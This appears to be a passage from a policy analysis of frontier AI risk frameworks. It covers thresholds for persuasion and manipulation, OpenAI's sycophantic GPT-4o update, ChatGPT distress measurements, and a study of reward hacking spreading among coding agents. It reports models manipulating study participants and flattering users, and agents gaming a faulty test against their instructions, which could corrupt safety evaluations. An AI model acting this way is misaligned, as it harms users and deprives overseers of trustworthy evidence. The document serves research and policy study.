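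Comparing risks within one company avoids some of these problems, because the same staff and commercial interests shape every threshold. Google DeepMind had the longest list of risks of the twelve, and its cyberattack threshold had an alert and a set of tests. Its manipulation threshold was "exploratory". It offered levels for misalignment only as illustrations and declined to say how much risk it would accept. Adding manipulation and misalignment did not weaken the cyberattack threshold, but neither risk got an equally strong threshold.

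Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar gap for cyberattacks, one of the most established risk categories. It listed cyberattack as a capability that needed investigation but set no threshold for it, because the company did not yet know what level or safeguards would be appropriate. Testers had been measuring models' hacking skills for years by then, so the harm being too broad or too slow to test doesn't explain the missing threshold.

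## Manipulation: can a societal risk be given a threshold?

Manipulation is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a framework can broaden its scope and still keep its thresholds. It can affect elections and public opinion, but it often works through conversations, which researchers can stage and measure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Shanghai laboratory have all tried to set levels for it, and under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories that provide the most advanced models must do so.

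*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating his customer, while a doctor who shows a patient the results of a drug trial is only persuading her. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

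### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

When OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, persuasion was one of its four tracked risks. The company reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could supply it at almost no cost. It therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match:

| Level | What the model can match | OpenAI's concern | Rule |
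|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common | Release allowed |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams | Release allowed |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Development allowed, but not release |
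| Critical | Nobody: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets | No further development |

The rules applied to a model's rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model rated High if its safeguards reduced the rating to Medium.

This was a strong commitment about what happens when a model crosses the level, but the method for measuring whether it had done so was weaker. Testers could check for Medium by giving some people a newspaper article and others the model's version, then comparing how far each group changed its mind. They could not do the same for High, because they could not recruit a national political leader for the comparison. Such a leader's influence also depends on fame, an organisation and years of trust, so a model could write equally good speeches without having the same influence.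 A test for Critical would be unethical, since it would have to get people to act against their own interests.

Cyberattack thresholds have less of this problem, because testers can let a model attack a replica of a company's network, whereas they have no way to replicate a country's voters. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels for all four risks were speculative and promised to refine them.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

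In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework instead of refining the levels. It wrote that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that the risks did not fit its criteria for tracked categories.

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, but it referred to its definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A model that swung a national election might cause none of these, or none that an assessor could trace to it. On this reading, the definition excludes election manipulation because of the type of harm, however large that harm is.

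OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other means. It bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations, in which a group secretly coordinates many accounts to shift public opinion. It also supports a technical standard for showing where images and other media came from, and bills on the subject in Florida and California. These measures could reduce the harm, but none sets a threshold at which the company would withhold a model.

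Parts of the old category survived in 2025. The 2023 version had included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access or information. OpenAI moved social engineering to long-range autonomy and deception to undermining safeguards, both of which were on its list of research categories. It therefore kept studying, within the framework, how a model might fool an employee during a cyberattack. Manipulation of the public was on neither of the framework's lists, although OpenAI continued to study persuasion elsewhere.

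*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of CDT warned of a "troubling trend" if companies deprioritise risks just as their models come close to posing them.

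An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation defended OpenAI. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, because it is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell and MIT that illustrates the ambiguity. It found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories.

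The ambiguity is a good reason not to treat persuasive ability as harmful in itself, but a weaker reason to have no threshold, because hacking skills are also useful to defenders and OpenAI kept its thresholds for those. Bogen's objection is harder to answer. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to judge whether each new model was still below High and publish a rating. After April 2025 it no longer had to make that judgement, so outsiders could not learn from the framework how close its models were to High.

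### Manipulation returns without a level

OpenAI covered manipulation again in May 2026, in the document it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The EU Code requires signatories that provide the most advanced models to assess manipulation and set risk tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and refers to "this risk tier", but the published section contains no tier. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still at an early stage with manipulation.

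OpenAI has also changed its definition of the risk. In 2023 it assessed how convincing a model's output was. It now defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. This definition is closer to what worries governments, but it is harder for testers to measure in a model.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing before it. Suppose 500 accounts each ask a model for ten ordinary posts about a hospital closure. A tester who saw one request would find nothing wrong with it, and a model that refused it would be useless to local journalists. Someone monitoring the service could notice that the accounts use the same payment card and send nearly identical prompts. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about phishing emails, where the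 danger depends on information the model doesn't have.

The argument is convincing for finding campaigns, but monitoring also has limits. OpenAI can see what people generate on its service, but not how many voters read or believe the resulting posts, and it cannot see a campaign that uses another company's model. If OpenAI discovers a campaign after the vote, closing the accounts will not change the election result.

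A preference for monitoring doesn't explain the missing threshold either, since a company can set a threshold for what its monitors find. OpenAI could promise, for example, to stop producing political messages about an election if it discovered three coordinated networks targeting that election within a month. Choosing the number would be hard, but no harder than deciding how many "hardened" systems a model must break into to cross a threshold.

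### Google DeepMind's threshold and nine studies

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed it from its own. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The baseline for additional harm is a world without generative AI, which should keep the threshold from rising as each new model becomes normal.

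Google DeepMind accepts part of OpenAI's reasoning. In the April 2026 version of its framework, it notes that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It uses this to argue against very costly protection for the model's weights, but it keeps manipulation in the framework and recommends the same level of security as for cyberattacks and weapons. The threshold remains exploratory, and Google DeepMind has not given manipulation one of its lower levels for significant but less than severe harm.

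To find out what a model can do, Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. There was one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Each study followed the same steps:

1. *Starting view.* Participants rated their position from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, for example, some British participants rated their support for police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements.
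2. *Conversation or cards.* About a third of participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of them, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
3. *Final view.* Participants rated their position again.
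4. *Action.* They could make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also give up or risk some of their bonus payment, for example by donating it to a campaign group.

At the end, the researchers revealed that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

The table compares people who read the cards with people who talked to the model when it was instructed to manipulate them. The number in brackets is the odds ratio. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the model and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4, where 1 would mean that the model made no difference.

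| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 49% against 31% (2.10) | 65% against 35% (3.44) | 55% against 46% (1.42) |
| Became much surer of their first view | 56% against 47% (1.46) | 49% against 17% (4.76) | 59% against 58% (1.04)* |
| Made a commitment in principle | 40% against 34% (1.34) | 20% against 17% (1.20)* | 21% against 20% (1.07)* |
| Committed money | 15% against 12% (1.25)* | 62% against 52% (1.52) | 11% against 10% (1.16)* |

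(An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes 1, so there may have been no effect. The first row covers only people who began on the other side. The second covers those who began neutral or on the model's side.)

The model clearly changed opinions, but it had less effect on actions. In public policy, its advantage over the cards was 18 percentage points for changing sides, 7 for signing a petition and less than 3 for donating. The only clear effect on decisions about money was in finance, where participants were risking an extra bonus of about a dollar.

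### Why a single score would mislead

The results differed so much among the three subjects that Akbulut and colleagues concluded none was a good guide to the others. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, similarly recommends testing in the specific settings where people might misuse a model. If a developer set a limit at an odds ratio of 2 for changing sides, Gemini 3 Pro would exceed it in finance, narrowly exceed it in public policy and stay below it in health, so a developer that tested only health could report that the model was safe.

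The researchers tested only one model, so although they showed that its effect varied by subject, they could not show whether a model that is unusually persuasive about finance would also be unusually persuasive about politics. That would require running the same studies on several models.

Some of the variation also comes from the cards. The health cards contained invented user reviews, and 58% of the relevant participants became much surer of their view after reading them. The finance cards contained analysts' opinions, and only 17% did. The odds ratio for that outcome is therefore far higher in finance, even though a larger share of people became surer after talking to the model about health (59%) than about finance (49%). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the cards could partly explain the differences between subjects. This is a serious weakness for a threshold,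 because a developer could lower its model's score by writing more persuasive cards.

The effects also differed between at least two of the countries for every outcome in every subject. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and public policy, even though fewer of them became surer of their views. This supports Radsch's point that the danger of persuasion depends on the audience, although the studies did not include children or test especially vulnerable people.

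Counting manipulative techniques would be a poor substitute for recruiting thousands of people, though it would be cheaper. In the policy studies, the researchers used another AI model to look for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's messages when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming other groups and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they examined.

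The success measure has the opposite problem, because it includes honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models persuaded people mainly by giving them many relevant facts. A model that explained a policy unusually well might therefore reach a threshold meant for manipulation. A developer needs to measure both how often a model uses unfair methods and how far people change their minds. It would also need a rule for cases where the two measures give conflicting results.

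### Why Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert

Before it published the nine studies, Google DeepMind had to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro was near the threshold. Its November 2025 report describes a smaller test with 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. The test measured changes in belief, willingness to donate and willingness to sign a petition.

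Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did significantly better than the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, and Google DeepMind reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds". Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, with and without instructions to persuade, but Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made it more effective. The company based its decision mainly on effectiveness because its threshold concerns harmful outcomes, not unfair methods.

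Google DeepMind has explained in general terms how it sets an alert level. The level may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, and should leave enough margin for the company to notice a dangerous model before the next full assessment. But its account of the manipulation test does not give the odds ratio or percentage that would have triggered the alert. If the British results were similar to those of the later policy studies, the alert must be set well above the performance of a model that changes the minds of 49% of opponents, compared with 31% for cards. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is set at 60%, 80% or some combination of measures.

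The lack of a difference between the two models is also only weak evidence that persuasion has stopped improving. If about half of the people who talk to a model change their views, even a study with 421 people per model would have only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, and it would usually miss a difference of 5. Several generations of models could each improve by 5 points without any appearing significantly more persuasive than the last. Comparing each model with a fixed level would eventually reveal the trend, which is a good reason to publish such a level.

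The launch test also included only people in the UK, and the later studies found that British results predict Indian ones poorly. Outside testers working for Google DeepMind also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy, and reported few overtly harmful answers. This is useful evidence of what the model will write, but it doesn't show whether anyone would believe it.

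### Most models over the line in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Lab had reached a less reassuring result in July 2025. It counted persuasion or manipulation as successful if a person's opinion shifted significantly after a dialogue. Most of the 18 models it tested influenced people effectively, so it placed them in the yellow zone, above the yellow line but below the red one. Persuasion was the only area in which it firmly placed most models in that zone. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores for persuasion than older ones.

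Google DeepMind tested a newer model four months later and concluded that it was not near an alert. The two results are compatible because both organisations found that models can change opinions in conversation, but they used different thresholds. In Shanghai, an effective influence on opinion was enough for a warning, while Google DeepMind's threshold also requires a reasonable expectation of severe harm. The choice of threshold therefore determined the results at least as much as the models did, and neither organisation has shown how large a change in opinion would be dangerous.

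The tests also differed in who was being persuaded, since the Shanghai laboratory's definition of persuasion includes changing the opinions of other AI models. Using models in place of people makes testing much cheaper, but it can change the results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with AI ones, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its messages when instructed to manipulate, about twice the rate with real people. They attribute the gap mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave in conversation. A level derived from simulated conversations might therefore be wrong for conversations with people.

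### From one conversation to an election

Google DeepMind made manipulation measurable by reducing it to the effect of one conversation on one person. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their studies only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies. They also did not test the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns, which is central to OpenAI's definition.

A rough calculation shows how much is missing. Suppose 10 million people vote and one candidate leads by 1 percentage point, or 100,000 votes. To reverse the result, a campaign would have to get just over 50,000 of the leader's voters to switch to the other candidate. In the policy studies, a conversation changed the minds of 18 more opponents in every 100 than the cards did.

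- If every change of mind led to a change of vote, the campaign would need about 280,000 conversations.
- If one in five did, it would need about 1.4 million.
- If one in fifty did, it would need about 14 million, which is more than the number of voters.

The same test result is therefore consistent with a serious threat to the election and with almost none. The studies don't show which is more likely, because they measured opinions immediately after the conversation, and some of the change may fade before polling day. Voters may also hold firmer views about parties than about a single policy. The researchers paid participants to exchange at least five messages and did not let them leave the browser window to check what they had read, whereas a voter at home can close the chat or look up the claim.

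The studies could also understate the risk. They used only text and did not test highly personalised manipulation, and a real campaign could talk to the same person every day for months. King writes that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and models that can act on a user's behalf. It is also looking for an ethical way to test deeply held beliefs, on which people might be easier to influence.

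Even a perfect estimate of the effect on votes would leave out part of the harm. If two parties used equally persuasive models, the effects might cancel out and leave the election result unchanged, but millions of people would still have made up their minds under manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues count this as a harm in itself because it undermines a person's ability to decide freely, but Google DeepMind's threshold covers only the outcome. Casting doubt on the news media could also do lasting damage to public trust, whoever wins, and a study that ends after one conversation cannot detect that damage.

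Monitoring could show how many people a model reaches, which is one of the missing numbers. EU regulators have begun to discuss this kind of evidence. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support systemic risk assessments, as reported in CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information would complement tests before release, whereas OpenAI tends to present monitoring as the better alternative to such tests for manipulation.

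A developer could combine the two in one threshold. It might promise to restrict political persuasion in a country before an election if its model's success rate at changing minds was at least 15 percentage points higher than that of printed arguments, and if more than 100,000 users there discussed the election with it each week. The developer could measure both numbers without knowing how many votes would change. Similarly, Anterola and colleagues could base a cyber threshold on a simulated attack without relying on their estimate of the damage. This threshold for persuasion would not cover campaigns that used the model to write posts for people who never talked to it. Those would need a separate limit based on the coordinated networks the developer finds.

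## Harms outside the tracked categories, and whether they could be measured

Developers have at least tried to assess manipulation, but their frameworks mostly leave out harm to people who confide in chatbots, cheating that spreads from one AI agent to another, and job losses among young people. Researchers have since measured some aspect of each. Their results help show whether earlier action was prevented by a missing test, by the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause, or because the people who had the evidence lacked power.

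### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

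OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, yet its release process included no test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own rules for how its models should behave had an entire section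 against sycophancy.

At that time, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and the checks for severe harm covered risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither would show what happens when a model always agrees with an unhappy user.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. No threshold required this, but OpenAI withdrew the update within about four days of finishing the release. The capability thresholds that its models reached in 2025 and 2026 led to safeguards and a delay, but not to a withdrawal. The cause of the flattery was easy to identify because a single update had changed one model, which OpenAI could compare with the previous version. OpenAI withdrew the update without giving an estimate of how many people it had harmed.

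OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad "personality" as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. This is almost the reverse of its rule for tracked categories, which covers only risks that OpenAI can measure. The new promise specifies an action but no level, so it fails the first two tests of an actionable threshold. Under it, the testers' doubts could still have been enough to stop the April update. But OpenAI was already free to act on those doubts, and chose to release the model.

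### Measuring distress in ChatGPT conversations

Six months later, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress, along with several measures of how well its models responded. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated version of GPT-5 with earlier models:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Acceptable answers in OpenAI's automated test, before and after the update | Fall in poor answers in real use | Fall in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
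|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27%, then 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77%, then 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50%, then 97% | about 80% | 42% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the first share at about 560,000 people a week and each of the others at about 1.2 million, though some people are in more than one group.

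These figures show how many people a bad update could reach, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many of these people would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and a good answer may have helped some of them find a doctor.

The shares would also make a fragile threshold, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users really do show signs of suicidal intent, and that the detector finds 1,200 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, which is about 500 people, OpenAI will report a share of 0.17%. If a revision of the detector raises the rate of false alarms to 0.1%, the reported share rises to 0.22% although no user has changed. An alert set at 0.2% would go off for no reason. (These error rates are invented, but OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its estimates a lot.)

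The quality of the model's answers is a better measure, since OpenAI controls it and can test it before release. In October 2025, OpenAI added two tests to its standard set, one for emotional reliance and one for psychosis, mania and isolated delusions. It already had tests for suicide and self-harm. In the new tests, another AI model checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced the tests, gives the scores but no minimum score for a model to reach.

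The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the old model's score by design. As an extreme case, suppose two models each fail at random in 10% of difficult conversations. A test made up only of the first model's failures would give it 0% and the second 90%, although neither is better. The smaller falls OpenAI estimates for real use are a more believable measure of what users experienced.

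A pass level would also require agreement on what counts as a good answer. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge the same answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. That is a reason to be careful about setting the level at 95%, but not to go without one. For example, OpenAI could promise not to release any model whose rate of poor answers is more than a tenth higher than the October 2025 version's, as graded by the same method.

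OpenAI has since extended the testing. It ran both new tests before releasing GPT-5.1, and its safety report on that model added measurements from live use because the release tests focus on near-worst cases. Many of these tests are very long conversations in which an earlier model has already answered badly. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first tests designed for users under 18, along with mental-health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers. It runs its standard tests without the product's other safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar". That phrase, from OpenAI's description of the tests, implies a pass level but doesn't state it.

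Only OpenAI could have stopped the April update, but it lacked a test that its own researchers could have supplied. It now has tests but has not published a threshold, and doing so depends more on its willingness to commit itself than on method. Attribution is harder, because it requires determining whether a particular death or breakdown would have happened without the chatbot.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

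Companies increasingly use groups of AI agents that read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking spreads in such groups. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. He registered each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

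Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade the agent to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and told it to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone, 94% when it could see a file in which a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted", and 4% when the file contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case.

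Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat cheated too. A developer that judged the reviewer by the share of cheats it caught would have scored it above 99% and missed the later cheating.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

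The network result is less secure than the others. All 3,055 submissions on a second problem followed the rule, so the evidence for spread through networks comes from a single programming problem. Agents' later exposure to cheating neighbours was also not random. The stronger evidence comes from the experiments in which Vaid changed only what an agent saw in the file. But those experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them he planted the first cheat.

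A test of one agent working alone would have made GPT-5.6 Luna look fairly safe, and the model would have passed if its developer had set a 10% limit on cheating. Such a test could also have ranked models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Terra when neither had seen a cheat (9% against 17%), but more often after seeing one accepted cheat (86% against 58%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Not every Claude model is resistant, though. In another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

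An evaluator could find most of this without running 256 agents. In many of the experiments, a single agent worked beside a file that Vaid had prepared, and even one added sentence could make a large difference. When he told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Developers could add both conditions to their existing tests with little extra work. They could then set a limit on cheating after exposure and, if a model exceeded it, withhold features that let its agents work in teams until the developers had fixed the problem.

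The obstacle was therefore the lack of a method, and Vaid has largely supplied one for programming tasks. Developers can change the model, while the companies that deploy agents decide what goes into the shared file. Vaid advises those companies to label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and to ensure that warnings from honest agents arrive before that point. Attribution becomes harder when agents from several developers share a file, because one company's model may start the cheating and another's may spread it.

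Cheating on a programming test is far less serious than 50 deaths, but it could still matter to a frontier framework because developers also use agents to write and check their own safety tests. If one agent found a way to fake a passing result on those tests and others copied it, the developer could no longer rely on the evidence behind its thresholds for cyberattacks or weapons. Vaid did not test safety work, so this is an inference from his results.

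### Young workers in the United States and Canada

Of these harms, employment has the most data and the least connection to any particular model. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do or was already doing. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths.

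If employment in the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, which is 19% below 110. About half of this headline 19% reflects growth in other jobs. Older workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

Statistics Canada reached a different result in October 2026. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or caused more people to leave their jobs, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency's researchers compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs where AI could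 more easily replace people (from 3.2% to 3%).

Both results can be true. The American study counts people in work, while the Canadian figures are for new hires. The Canadian age group is also much wider and includes teenagers in part-time jobs, whereas the American study covers only full-time workers. A problem confined to graduates looking for their first professional job would therefore be harder to see in the Canadian data. The American sample also has more large companies and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. A Bank of Canada report falls between the two, finding no broad change in the labour market but some signs that the most exposed occupations have become harder to enter than in 2019.

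Neither study establishes that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, lists American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth among the factors that make AI's effect hard to isolate. Hiring for programming-heavy jobs, for example, fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

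Better data might settle whether AI as a whole is responsible, but it wouldn't show which model was. The researchers measure exposure by occupation, so a junior accountant has the same score whether her employer uses ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or no AI at all. One of the American measures uses records of how people use Claude, but only to sort occupations by the kind of work people give to AI, so it can't show which jobs Claude replaced. Comparing companies that adopted AI with those that didn't would be more direct, but companies already planning to cut staff may be more likely to adopt it.

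Timing also makes the gap hard to use in a release decision. The American gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, and many companies released models in between. Suppose a law had required developers to pause when the gap reached 18%. By the time researchers published the figure, employers would have been using the models responsible for months, and the pause would delay whichever developer happened to have a new model ready.

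Governments are in a better position because they can respond without finding the cause. In the United States, for example, unemployed people can already get extra weeks of benefits when their state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A government could similarly promise to pay for more apprenticeships if the gap for young workers stayed above 20% for a year. The Stanford researchers regularly publish the indicators needed for such a rule, but nobody has set a level that would trigger a specific action.

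The obstacles for a developer are therefore attribution and authority. A labour ministry has the authority to help workers, but it usually has no authority over a model's release.

### Should ordinary law deal with these harms?

A defender of narrow assessment could accept all of this and say that it supports the narrow view, because societies already have product safety rules, consumer law and labour policy, and each suits one kind of harm better than a framework written for catastrophes would.

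The argument for leaving these harms to existing law is strong for chatbots. A product safety regulator can order a recall after a few injuries, without waiting for 50 deaths in one incident, and a court can award compensation, which a capability threshold cannot do. Consumer law can deal with a company that makes misleading claims about its product or designs it to exploit lonely customers. These laws also apply to small companies. Someone can become dependent on a companion app that runs on an old and fairly weak model, which an assessment of frontier models would not examine.

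The main weakness of relying on ordinary law for these harms is that it depends on evidence the developer holds. Outsiders could not have produced OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, because only OpenAI can search the conversations, and it published the figure voluntarily. A bereaved family that goes to court may also wait years for a judgment, by which time the company has replaced the model several times. Governments could leave the penalties to ordinary law but require developers to publish such measurements regularly. The EU's duty to report deaths and serious harm to health is a partial step towards this.

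The case for ordinary policy is even stronger for employment, because retraining and unemployment benefits help people regardless of why they lost their jobs. But a slow change in hiring seldom forces a government to act in time.

Legal and commercial remedies work least well for cheating among agents. If the agents produce faulty software for a customer, contract law gives the customer a remedy and the developer a reason to improve. But if they work inside the developer's own safety team, there is no customer to complain or product to recall, and outsiders may never learn that a test result was false. Only the developer can test for this cheating before it does damage. Supporters of a short list of tracked categories give the same reason for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.
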